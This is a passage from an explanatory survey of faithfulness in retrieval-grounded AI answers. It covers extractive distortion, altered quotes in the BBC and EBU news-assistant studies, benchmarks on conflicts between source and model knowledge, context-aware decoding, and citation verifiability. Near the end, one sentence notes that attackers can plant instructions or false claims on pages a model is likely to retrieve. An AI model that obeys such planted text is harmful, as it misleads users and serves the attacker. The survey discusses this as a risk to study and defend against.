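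The researchers coded grammatical forms and did not judge whether the evidence justified them, so a claim they counted as an overgeneralization may still be accurate. They counted a change from "was associated" to "is associated", for example, though many readers would hardly notice the difference. Other changes are more serious. An abstract on women with a history of gestational diabetes reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The researchers list this as a change of tense, but it also turns a correlation into a cause.

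### Misleading with the source's own words

Copying "was associated with" would have avoided that error, but copying can also change the meaning. In the simplest example, Answer A copies "The drug lowered blood pressure in adults" but leaves out the age limit that comes next.

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often excerpting distorts a source. They ran 16 extractive systems on 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, producing 1,600 summaries made entirely of copied sentences or parts of sentences. Two annotators checked each summary for five problems, and 484 summaries (30.3 percent) had at least one.

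| Problem | What goes wrong | Summaries affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect reference | A word such as "he" or "that" now points to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Incomplete reference | Such a word no longer points to anything clear | 15.4% |
| Incorrect connection | A sentence or fragment seems to follow from the wrong neighbor | 1.1% |
| Incomplete connection | A linking word such as "but", or a fragment, has lost the text it depends on | 10.7% |
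| Other misleading selection | The choice of sentences leaves a false impression | 4.9% |

Systems made several of these errors with one article on Mount Everest. The article opened with the fact that most climbers fail to reach the summit, followed by "But they do leave their trash." The next paragraph began "That's why" and described an Indian army team's plan to collect the waste. One system kept the opening sentence and the paragraph about the army but left out the sentence about trash, so the team seemed to be going because climbers fail. Another system placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the peak.

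The 30.3 percent figure includes many summaries that are confusing rather than false. Only incorrect references and incorrect connections make a summary say something that the article does not support, and together they affect at most 5 percent of the summaries. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 30 percent of abstractive summaries from the same news collection were not supported by their sources. The comparison is rough because the systems and annotators differed, but extraction produced unsupported summaries much less often.

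The rate of misleading selection is less certain because annotators disagreed about which summaries were misleading. Zhang and colleagues counted a summary only if both annotators found it misleading, which gave a rate of 4.9 percent. Counting summaries that either annotator found misleading would have given 9.3 percent. Both annotators thought one summary could lead readers to believe that football players and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest.

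Some ways of selecting text are much safer than others. The system with the fewest problems took the first three sentences of each article, which usually make sense together. The two systems with the most problems chose whatever text best matched the words of a human-written summary, often from the middle of the article. In retrieval-grounded generation, cutting pages into chunks could cause similar problems before the model writes anything, since a chunk can also begin with "That's why" and leave out the reason.

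The usual faithfulness metrics mostly miss these problems. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the annotators' overall judgments, FactCC scored 0.11, DAE 0.05 and QuestEval 0.17. A metric that Zhang and colleagues built for extracts, which checks for lost references and missing context, scored 0.54. The human evaluations of copying in the previous section would probably have missed many of these problems too, because annotators judged single sentences or headlines. Those experiments show that copying reduces errors within a sentence, but they provide little evidence about errors that arise between sentences.

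### Rewording inside quotation marks

Readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be exact, so changing them is an error even if the meaning survives. The BBC tested for this in a study published in February 2025. It gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them questions about the news, and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew the topics reviewed 362 answers and found significant problems in 51 percent. They also found that 13 percent of the quotes attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article, as Nieman Lab reported.

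The journalists also found that 19 percent of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses*. In one example, Gemini claimed that Britain's National Health Service recommends that smokers quit by methods other than vaping, when it does recommend vaping as a way to quit.

The BBC then repeated the study with the EBU on a larger scale. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 common questions in May and June 2025, and evaluated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31 percent), followed by problems with accuracy (20 percent) and missing context (14 percent).

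The overall figure includes problems other than distortion, such as missing links and some inaccuracies that came from out-of-date sources. The reviewers also worked for the organizations whose articles they had asked the assistants to use, which gave them expertise but also a stake in the result. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quote, 12 percent had a significant problem with the quote's accuracy. The rate was 20 percent for Gemini and 4 percent for Copilot. The 13 percent in the earlier study is a share of quotes, not answers, so the two figures do not show whether quotation improved.

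The examples include at least three different errors. In an article about a strike in Birmingham, a union leader said that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000". Perplexity quoted her as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000". This would be a fair paraphrase, and an entailment classifier would probably accept it. The only serious error is putting it in quotation marks. In a second case, Perplexity changed the meaning as well. The European Parliament had declared that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation", but in Perplexity's version they "remain unmet".

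In the third, ChatGPT quoted the words "balanced and fair" correctly but attributed them to President Zelensky. It was Yulia Svyrydenko, a Ukrainian minister, who had used them about a minerals deal. A developer can easily catch altered quotes by searching the source for the exact words, but this search would not catch the wrong speaker.

There are signs of improvement. Among answers that the BBC reviewed, the share with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two studies, although most of the assistants in the first round were paid versions and all those in the second were free. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45 percent figure from the previous October. By then the models behind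 that figure, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were at least a year old.

### Errors of wording and errors of selection

Copying whole sentences prevents errors introduced by rewording. Zhang and colleagues point out that wrong names and wrong verbs, the most frequent errors in abstractive summaries, cannot occur inside an extracted sentence. Copying also rules out changes of tense, new recommendations and outside facts within the sentence, because each requires words that the source sentence does not contain.

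Copying only the words gives much less protection. This answer to the blood-pressure question takes every word from the source but reverses the finding: "The drug had no effect in adults under 65 but lowered blood pressure in older patients." Its copy coverage is 1.0, the same as for an exact quotation. Its copy density is 3.5, compared with 16 for the original sentence, because swapping the two results breaks the sentence into five fragments.

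Dropped qualifiers, lost references and one-sided evidence come from what a system selects, so copying a higher share of the words does not prevent them. A system can also combine two facts wrongly, either by merging them in its own words or by putting two copied fragments side by side, as in the summary about the Everest deaths.

Copying longer passages can reduce selection errors, but when an excerpt leaves out what a word like "he" or "that" refers to, a little rewording may work better. Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple program that replaces the misleading word with the name or phrase it stood for in the article. It correctly repaired 16 of the 28 incorrect references they tried it on.

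## When the model follows its sources too little or too much

Copying whole sentences keeps a model's own additions out of an answer. In any other answer, a fact can come from the source or from the model's parametric knowledge, and when the two conflict, either can be wrong. A model may repeat outdated knowledge even though the search found a correct, newer article, or it may drop a correct answer it learned in training because the search returned a bad page.

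Context reliance is how much an answer follows the source rather than the model's parametric knowledge (what it learned in training). It can rarely be judged from a single answer, because when the source is correct, a correct answer could have come from either.

### Asking the same question three times

Researchers separate the two influences by changing the source and keeping the question the same:

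1. Ask with no source, which shows what the model would answer from parametric knowledge.
2. Ask with a source that supports the right answer.
3. Ask with a source that supports a wrong answer.

In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) used this design for 81 health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. They collected 920 pairs of real web pages, one supporting "yes" and the other "no". Experts had already established the right answers from scientific evidence. In most other studies, researchers create the wrong source by changing a name or number in a correct one.

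The researchers define two failure rates. *R*₀ and *W*₀ are the sets of cases that the model gets right and wrong with no source. *W*₊ is the set it gets wrong with a correct source, and *W*₋ is the set it gets wrong with a wrong source.

- Keeping a wrong answer despite a correct source: P(*W*₊ | *W*₀) = |*W*₀ ∩ *W*₊| / |*W*₀|
- Giving up a right answer for a wrong source: P(*W*₋ | *R*₀) = |*R*₀ ∩ *W*₋| / |*R*₀|

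The first is over-reliance on parametric knowledge, and the second is over-reliance on context. Here is an example with invented counts for 200 questions.

| Answer with no source | Correct source: right | Correct source: wrong | Wrong source: right | Wrong source: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right (150) | 145 | 5 | 90 | 60 |
| Wrong (50) | 35 | 15 | 4 | 46 |

The first rate is 15/50, or 30 percent, and the second is 60/150, or 40 percent. Both are needed because a model that ignored every source would score 100 percent on the first and 0 on the second, while one that always followed its source would score 0 on the first and 100 percent on the second. Neither rate counts the five questions in the top row that the model got wrong only after reading a correct source.

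The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the study's models. Meditron3 is a version of Llama 3.1 with extra medical training.

| Model | No source | Correct page | Wrong page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 |
| Meditron3 8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 |

Llama kept 66.5 percent of its wrong answers when given a correct page and gave up 58.7 percent of its right answers when given a wrong one. For Meditron3, the rates were 38.3 and 31.9 percent. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues conclude that models fail more often by relying too much on what they learned in training than by believing a misleading page.

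That is true of the rates but not of the number of errors. Llama was initially wrong in only 22 percent of cases, so the wrong answers it kept amount to about 15 percent of all cases. Wrong pages turned right answers into wrong ones in about 40 percent of all cases. Correct pages also turned right answers into wrong ones in 15 percent of cases, which over-reliance on parametric knowledge cannot explain. The pages average 2,347 words, and Llama may have misread some of them. It probably kept some of its wrong answers for the same reason.

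The benchmark has only 81 distinct questions. The right answer is "no" in 73.5 percent of cases, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored higher than Llama did when it was given correct pages.

### Small errors get through more easily

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) ran a similar test but controlled the error more precisely. They asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, first with no source and then with documents whose answers they had changed by varying amounts. The models are now mainly of historical interest.

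| Model | Gave up a right answer for a wrong source | Kept a wrong answer despite a correct source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |

Here models relied on the context too much far more often than too little. One likely reason is that a model gives lower probability to its own answer about an exact dose or date than to its answer about whether a well-known treatment works. The lower the probability a model gave its own answer, the more often it followed the document.

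The models also followed large errors less often than small ones. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a source. It answered 45 mg when given a document with the figure changed to 45 mg, but answered 20 mg again when the figure was changed to 300 mg. A plausible error is therefore more likely to reach the reader, who is also less likely to notice it.

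Wu and colleagues used the models' confidence to choose between the answer a model gives without a source and the one it gives with a source. Their correction ranks each answer's probability against those of other answers of the same kind and keeps the answer that ranks higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 percent, but it kept its own wrong answers about four times as often as before.

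Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how often the source is wrong, and the test contained far more errors than ordinary retrieval would. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that the correction does more harm than good when the source is right in more than three quarters of conflicts.

When the researchers added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o followed the wrong answer in 38 percent of cases instead of 58 percent. But it also used correct documents slightly less often, in 87 percent of cases instead of 90 percent.

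### Benchmarks that reward false answers

ClashEval counts an answer as right if it is true, while other benchmarks count it as right if it follows the source, even when the source is false.

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about why a tree branch floats on water, paired with an invented passage about the magnetic properties of wood. The benchmark counts "wood is magnetic" as correct and "wood is buoyant" as an error. The prompt tells the model to use only the information provided, so an answer that ignores the passage also ignores the instruction.

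About 1,000 of FaithEval's 4,900 problems are of this kind. In another 2,400, the source lacks the information needed and the model should answer "unknown". In the remaining 1,500, two documents disagree and the model should answer "conflict". A model with a high overall score may therefore be cautious about weak evidence but still repeat nonsense from a source. *Thomson* (2026), an evaluation for legal work, uses only the "unknown" and "conflict" problems, which resemble incomplete case files and contradictory search results.

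*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents ConFiQA, a benchmark in which every source is false. The researchers took facts about popular subjects from Wikidata, had GPT-4 write a passage about each, and replaced the key names. In one example, the altered text makes the English footballer Bobby Moore an American and Željko Komšić the president of the United States. Asked who is head of state of Moore's country, a model gives a "faithful" answer if it names Komšić and a "stubborn" one if it names Charles III.

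On the simplest questions, GPT-4o repeated the false answer 12.1 percent of the time and gave the true one 56.7 percent of the time. The older and much smaller Llama 2 7B repeated the false answer 61.5 percent of the time. Bi, Huang and colleagues conclude that more advanced models tend to be less faithful to their sources.

GPT-4o's result on ConFiQA looks very different from its result on ClashEval, where it followed a wrong source 61 percent of the time. But ConFiQA tests widely known facts, so false claims are easier to spot. Its scoring also doesn't count an answer as faithful if the answer rejects the false claim or mentions the true one. A reply such as "The passage names Komšić, but the British head of state is Charles III" would count as stubborn, although many readers would find it the most helpful answer.

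The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train models to prefer the faithful answers. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. Here, the preferred answer followed the false passage and the other answer was true. The table gives results for the simplest questions.

| Model | False answers, before | False answers, after | True answers, before | True answers, after |
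| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 92.3% | 25.6% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 69.7% | 44.3% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 74.3% | 43.3% | 11.6% |

This is a large improvement by the benchmark's definition, and it might also be one in practice if the system's documents are reliable and up to date. In a system that searches the open web, the same training would make the model repeat more of the web's errors. The researchers report no loss of ability on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, but that test gives the model no documents, so it doesn't measure whether the model repeats errors from them.

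Training can also make a model follow its sources too little. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* that methods for making models more factual can make them overconfident in their parametric knowledge and less faithful to their sources. Long and colleagues used both FaithEval and ConFiQA to evaluate CopyPasteLLM, a model they trained to copy, so its scores on these benchmarks partly measure how readily it repeats false text.

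*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) describes a faithfulness test that needs no false statements. It pairs each question with two sources, one that contains the key information and one that lacks it. A faithful model answers when given the first source and declines when given the second. A model that answers from parametric knowledge regardless of the source fails when given the second, even if its answers are true.

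### The right amount of reliance depends on the task

A system may retrieve the same conspiracy theorist's article for a user who wants a summary of it and for one who asks whether the theory is true, but only the first user is asking what the article says. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) argue in *Task Matters* that research on conflicts has concentrated on questions where the model should follow the source and has neglected tasks that need parametric knowledge.

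To establish each model's own answers, the researchers first asked each question in several ways and kept only the answers that were consistent. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, plausibly contradicted it, or absurdly contradicted it. For example, if a model answered that debris from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage would credit Mars's gravity instead, and an absurd one would credit a dance party.

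The researchers used the same facts in several tasks. One was to extract a sentence from the passage, another to answer using only the passage, and a third to answer using only the knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, did badly on the third task. It gave its original answer 89.2 percent of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 33.7 percent when the passage plausibly contradicted it, and 71.8 percent when the passage was absurd. Changing how strongly the instructions were worded did not remove the pattern in the models tested.

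The result shows that GPT-5.2 could not ignore a plausible passage when told to. This doesn't mean it adopted a false belief in most cases, because the plausible passages came from existing datasets in which a question can have more than one acceptable answer, so some of them may have been right and the model wrong.

GPT-5.2 also had trouble when told to answer using only the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower for absurd passages than for ones that agreed with its prior knowledge. Adding an explanation to a contradictory passage made models follow the passage more, which helped when they were supposed to rely on it and hurt when they were not. Making a model rely more on retrieved text in every task will therefore improve its results on some tasks and worsen them on others.

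### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Many systems tell the model to decline to answer if the sources do not contain enough information. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (August 2026), Setiawan tested whether this instruction also protects against wrong information in the sources. The study used three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, and questions from two standard collections.

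In the misleading condition, one of the five passages supported a wrong answer. For example, when the question was who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", that passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. The other four passages were on related topics but contained no answer, so they gave the model no evidence of the error.

The models were told to decline when information was insufficient. They answered at most 1 percent of questions when the answer was missing, but an average of 41.6 percent when one passage was misleading. Asking them to reason step by step about whether the information was sufficient lowered this only to 37.8 percent. The instruction is inherently limited because a false passage can contain everything needed for an answer.

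Across five ways of deciding when to decline, the models declined about 70 percent of the time in the misleading condition and gave 2,350 answers. Of those, 59.6 percent repeated the planted claim, 4.3 percent were correct, and 36.2 percent were wrong in some other way.

The models gave up something they knew less often than the 4.3 percent figure suggests. With no passages, they answered only 12 percent of these questions correctly, so in most cases they had no correct answer to give up. A misleading source is especially dangerous when a model doesn't know the answer, but this is a different failure from the one ClashEval measured.

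Setiawan also tried running each model a second time without passages and declining to answer if the second run confidently gave a different answer. This cut the share of misleading cases answered to 13.3 percent. But when all the passages were good, it also cut the share of questions answered from 79.3 to 33.4 percent, because a model's own answer is a poor check on its sources when its parametric knowledge is poor.

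### Context-aware decoding

Developers can raise context reliance without any training by changing how the model chooses words. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice for each word, once with the source and once without. It then favors words that the source makes more probable. For a candidate word *y*, a question *x*, a source *c* and the answer so far, *y*₍<t₎, the new probability is proportional to

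*p*(*y* | *c*, *x*, *y*₍<t₎) × [*p*(*y* | *c*, *x*, *y*₍<t₎) / *p*(*y* | *x*, *y*₍<t₎)]^*α*

The number *α* sets the strength of the adjustment, and *α* = 0 gives ordinary decoding. In terms of the model's raw scores for each word, called logits, the same rule is

softmax[(1 + *α*) logit(*y* | *c*, *x*, *y*₍<t₎) − *α* logit(*y* | *x*, *y*₍<t₎)]

where softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

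In the paper's example, LLaMA, an older model, is asked how many football World Cups Argentina has won. The source lists victories in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers "Two". The table uses invented probabilities to show how the method could correct this with *α* = 1.

| Next word | With the source | Without the source | Adjusted weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 × 0.50/0.80 = 0.31 |
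| Three | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 × 0.40/0.10 = 1.60 |

"Two" is more likely than "Three" in both runs, but the source makes "Three" four times as likely as before. After the adjustment, "Three" is about five times as likely as "Two".

The arithmetic is the same when the source is false, so if the document wrongly listed five victories, the method would favor "Five". Shi and colleagues used false documents for one of their main tests, replacing the right answer with a random name. With the method, the share of questions for which the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA gave the planted name rose from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. Its accuracy with the original, correct documents also rose, from 23.8 to 34.0 percent. But the accuracy of FLAN-T5 11B, which already used its documents well, fell from 85.5 to 82.5 percent on the correct ones.

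Researchers were still working on this family of methods in 2026, in papers such as *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* and *Two Views, Two Strengths*. Augenstein (2025) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that a comparison of many techniques for improving the use of sources, from prompts to changes inside the model, found none that was clearly best.

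### What happens inside the model

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for signs of reliance inside Llama 2 7B, using the annotated answers in RAGTruth. They measured two parts of the model:

- **Attention heads**, which carry information between positions in the text. For each head, the researchers took the source tokens that received the most attention and measured how similar their internal representations were to that of the word being generated. A high score suggests that the model is using the source.
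- **Feed-forward layers**, which many researchers believe store parametric knowledge. The score for each layer is how much it changes the model's prediction of the next word.

Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher average source scores in faithful answers than in unfaithful ones. The heads whose scores differed most tended to be copying heads, which carry tokens from the prompt towards the output (correlation 0.41). The later feed-forward layers changed the predictions more in unfaithful answers than in faithful ones.

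To test for a causal link, the researchers disrupted the copying heads' attention and amplified the feed-forward layers associated with errors. Both changes reduced the probability of faithful answers more than the same changes to other heads and layers did. The copying heads usually attended to the right part of the source, but the model lost the information later in its computation.

The two scores also help detect errors. The researchers combined them by adding the feed-forward scores and subtracting the attention scores, each with a weight fitted to the data. The best version would rank an unfaithful RAGTruth answer from the 7B model as more suspicious than a faithful one about 75 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best existing method. This gain was small, but the gain on a second dataset was larger.

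The interpretation of the feed-forward scores is less certain than that of the interventions. Augenstein describes experiments in which removing most of a model's feed-forward neurons barely changed its predictions, which casts doubt on the idea that these layers store most of its knowledge. Llama 2 is also old and small, and larger models may combine the two kinds of knowledge differently.

### Following a source without copying it

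The score in *ReDeEP* compares internal representations, which can be similar for different words with related meanings. A paraphrase could therefore also score highly, so copying heads, despite their name, do not show that a model must copy its source to follow it.

An answer can copy more from a source yet rely on it less, as the blood-pressure example shows. Suppose a model learned in training that the drug works at every age, and then retrieves the report that it had no effect in older patients. Answer A, "The drug lowered blood pressure in adults", has a copy density of 7.0 but leaves out the finding that conflicts with what the model had learned. Answer B, "Younger adults saw a benefit; patients over 65 did not", includes that finding, so it follows the report over the model's parametric knowledge, even though its copy density is only 0.3.

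Copying can still make a model rely on its source. In experiments by Sun, Bai and Dredze, contradictions had little effect when models only had to extract a sentence, even an absurd one. They did much more damage when models had to answer from the passage less literally. The researchers scored the two tasks differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the result suggests that, besides clumsy paraphrasing, the trade-off arises because a model's parametric knowledge has more opportunity to affect the answer when the model isn't copying.

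If so, training the model to follow its source should recover some of the faithfulness lost through rewording. A model trained this way could be more faithful than a plain model that copies just as much, which would give it positive effective faithfulness. It would not necessarily be more accurate, because it would also repeat the source's mistakes in its own words, and a faithfulness metric would score those mistakes as fully faithful.

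### Deference or judgment

One argument for strict deference is that retrieved documents supply facts the model lacks. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o answered 9 percent of questions about recent news correctly without a source and 97 percent with a correct one. A model that rejected every surprising claim in its sources would lose much of this benefit, since news is often surprising. Company records, contracts and patient files may also contradict what is usually true.

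Deferring to the source also makes errors easier to trace. If an answer contains only what the source supports, a reader can check the source, and an operator can correct or remove a bad document. If the model substitutes its own answer without saying so, neither can tell what happened. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of model errors, holds that when a task supplies a text, the answer should be consistent with that text even if the text is wrong.

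Augenstein reports that serious conflicts are rare in the text that systems retrieve in practice, and that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject their sources. The same work found that altered sources changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change regularly, which is close to the opposite of what a retrieval system needs.

The argument for having the model judge its sources is that search systems select passages mainly for relevance, and a false passage can be as relevant as a true one. Wu and colleagues mention Google's AI summaries that told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the system had retrieved jokes or errors. Few users who ask a health question want an accurate paraphrase of dangerous advice. A model that follows any text it retrieves is also easier to attack, because someone can plant instructions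 or false claims on a page it is likely to find.

A system can avoid choosing between the two by attributing the claim and flagging the conflict: "The report found no benefit in patients over 65, but other trials did." This preserves the source's content and warns the reader. But a strict faithfulness metric would mark the second half as unsupported, and ConFiQA's scoring would count a similar reply as stubborn.

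Models do not yet reliably acknowledge disagreements between their sources. Sun, Bai and Dredze gave models two passages that supported different answers and expected them to mention both. When the contradiction was plausible, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100, about the same as the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B, which scored 60.2.

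## What readers gain and lose as answers copy less

Readers have to open an answer's sources to check whether it follows them, and this comparison gets harder as the answer rewords more. Worledge and colleagues, who defined the five levels between an extract and a free answer, built a system for each level and had people rate the answers and check the citations.

The researchers also surveyed 200 people about search engines and chatbots. Those who had used both tended to prefer a search engine for high-stakes questions. They valued its range of sources and knowing where an answer came from, whereas they liked chatbots for convenience and personalized answers. The experiment tested how far one system can offer both sets of advantages.

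### Seven systems and 480 questions

The 480 questions were of four kinds: ordinary Google searches, searches with "Explain to a third-grader" added in front, questions that require combining facts from several sources, and medical questions from consumers.

For each question, GPT-4 first made ten attempts at an answer consisting mostly of quotations, and the researchers kept the one with the fewest unquoted words. On average, 82 percent of the words were inside quotation marks. GPT-4 then rewrote this answer in three ways: as a paraphrase, as a shorter answer that the quotes entail, and as an answer with added information. The fifth system listed the passages that the quotes came from. All five used the same evidence, so differences between them do not come from the search.

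The other two systems could add citations after writing. In the first, GPT-4 answered from what it had learned in training, and a Google tool then looked for web pages that supported each sentence. The second was the public version of Gemini in August and September 2024.

Thirty-one crowd workers rated the answers' fluency and usefulness from 1 to 3. They also judged whether each sentence's sources together supported everything in it (citation coverage) and whether each citation supported at least one claim (citation precision). The researchers timed the coverage judgments and divided each time by the same person's average for quoted sentences, so that slow readers would not distort the comparison. Only 14 of the 31 returned a month later to check the citations of the last two systems.

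### What quotation cannot do

Answers that copied less were more fluent and seemed more useful. Worledge and colleagues report that usefulness rose by over 200 percent from the extracts to GPT-4 with citations added afterward. That cannot be the rise in the average rating, because on a scale from 1 to 3 the average can rise by at most 200 percent, and only if every extract scored 1 and every GPT-4 answer scored 3. The ranking of the systems is better evidence than the size of the gap. The top rating also required a concise answer, which put the extracts at a disadvantage because they averaged 236 words.

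Most quoted answers in the researchers' samples received the top rating for usefulness, so they did better than these percentages might suggest. The table shows how many fell short of that rating and their most common faults. An answer could have more than one fault.

| Type of question | Quoted answers below the top rating | Most common faults in those answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google searches | 31% | Too long (38%) |
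| Explanations for a third-grader | 28% | Unsuitable style (72%) |
| Combining facts | 26% | Too long (63%), no conclusion (53%) |
| Medical questions | 19% | Too long (80%) |

One question that required combining facts was whether the directors of the films *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division* came from the same country. The quoted answer consisted of four quotations, including one that called Enrique Dawi an Argentine director and one that called Reg Traviss a British one, but it didn't answer the question. The paraphrase restated the same facts at greater length and didn't answer it either, because a paraphrase may not draw conclusions. The entailed answer began with "No" and gave each director's nationality.

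For questions like this one, and for medical questions, paraphrasing did not raise the average usefulness rating above that of quotation. The average rose only when the system could also leave things out and draw conclusions. For example, when asked how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the system produced nine quotations, several of them about how to prick a finger and use the test strip, and a paraphrase has to keep all of that material.

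Explanations for third-graders improved at every step, because rewording alone can replace hard words. A quoted answer about the Episcopal Church used "synodical" and "bicameral". The paraphrase described groups of people who come together to decide things, and the entailed answer compared the church to a big team. But the entailed answer also included the claim that members "work together to make sure everyone agrees", whereas the source mentioned only shared authority. Usefulness ratings don't reflect an error like this, because the raters judged whether an answer seemed satisfying, not whether it was right.

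When the researchers had to search the web for sources, the systems that depended on retrieved passages also declined more often. They gave no answer to 44 of 300 questions, mostly because the search had failed, while GPT-4 with later citations declined four. When the dataset supplied good sources, the source-based systems answered all 300 questions, while GPT-4 with later citations declined 28.

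### What rewording costs a reader who checks

Citation coverage fell by about half from the extracts to GPT-4 with citations added later, but rewording accounts for little of the drop. The table divides each system's sentences into three groups, using counts from the paper's failure analysis.

| System | Fully supported | Cited, but not fully supported | Unsupported, with no citation | Words per answer |
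| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation | 90% | 3% | 7% | 57 |
| Paraphrase | 89% | 8% | 3% | 60 |
| Entailed answer | 85% | 12% | 3% | 33 |
| Answer with additions | 76% | 14% | 10% | 38 |
| GPT-4, citations added later | 43% | 18% | 38% | 34 |
| Gemini | 17% | 13% | 70% | 48 |

Coverage fell by only five percentage points from quotation to the entailed answer. The next drop, of nine points, is partly due to the experiment's design, since the researchers told GPT-4 to add information. By far the largest drop among their own systems came when GPT-4 wrote without any sources. That drop reflects a failure to find support for claims the model had already made, not an effect of rewording retrieved text.

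However, rewording can make unsupported sentences harder to spot, which coverage alone does not show. A reader can see at once that a sentence has no citation, but has to open the source to discover that a citation supports only half of the sentence. Most unsupported sentences had no citation in quoted answers but did have one in entailed answers. The share of sentences whose citation did not fully support them therefore rose from 3 to 12 percent, although overall coverage barely changed.

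Changed meaning accounts for only part of that rise. A program matched quotations to their sources by exact wording, but GPT-4 had to identify which quotes supported each reworded sentence. Some paraphrases may have been accurate but lacked a citation they needed.

Citation precision stayed between 95 and 100 percent for the systems that chose their quotes before writing. In a sample of quoted answers, three of 1,383 citations were wrong, all because the quote was out of context. One answer quoted a statement about property rights in India that was a quiz option in the source. Citations added after writing were wrong far more often, usually because the cited page shared keywords with the sentence but didn't support it. For a sentence about the purpose of plain English, the tool cited a style guide for international standards.

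Rewording also made checking slower. Paraphrased sentences took over 40 percent longer to check than quoted ones, and GPT-4 sentences with citations added afterward took up to three times as long as quoted ones. Errors do not explain the increase, because it remained when the researchers looked only at fully supported sentences. The number of citations may explain part of it, since GPT-4's cited sentences averaged 3.1 citations and quoted ones averaged 1.2.

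The guidelines told annotators to trust that every quotation was exact, so they only had to check its context. This gave quotation an advantage that it would not always have in practice. The news assistants that the BBC and EBU tested sometimes altered quotes, so their users could not safely have assumed that quotations were exact.

The times are also per sentence, and entailed answers have a little over half as many sentences as quoted ones. When every sentence had a citation, checking a whole entailed answer took about as long as checking a quoted one, or somewhat longer. Paraphrased answers took longer to check than this trend would suggest, because they were as long as the quoted answers but had no quotation marks to help the reader.

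Worledge and colleagues recommend extracts or quotations for lawyers and doctors who need to find passages in existing records, and paraphrases or entailed answers for rewriting such records for patients. Their results give little reason to prefer a paraphrase to an entailed answer. The best reason is that an entailed answer may drop a qualifier. They did not measure this, and citation coverage does not penalize omissions.

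### Usefulness and citations in early search engines

An earlier study, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), found a similar conflict in products already on the market. Thirty-four annotators judged how four search engines answered 1,450 queries in February and March 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of sentences, and 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The last column of the table gives BLEU, which scores the overlap in word sequences between a sentence and the passage supporting it.

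| Search engine | Usefulness (1 to 5) | Citation precision | Citation coverage | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% | 28.6 |

Usefulness and precision had a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains this. A copied sentence almost always matches its source, but it may not answer the question. When Liu and colleagues asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat gave a largely irrelevant answer, with accurate citations, by copying statements about biological evolution.

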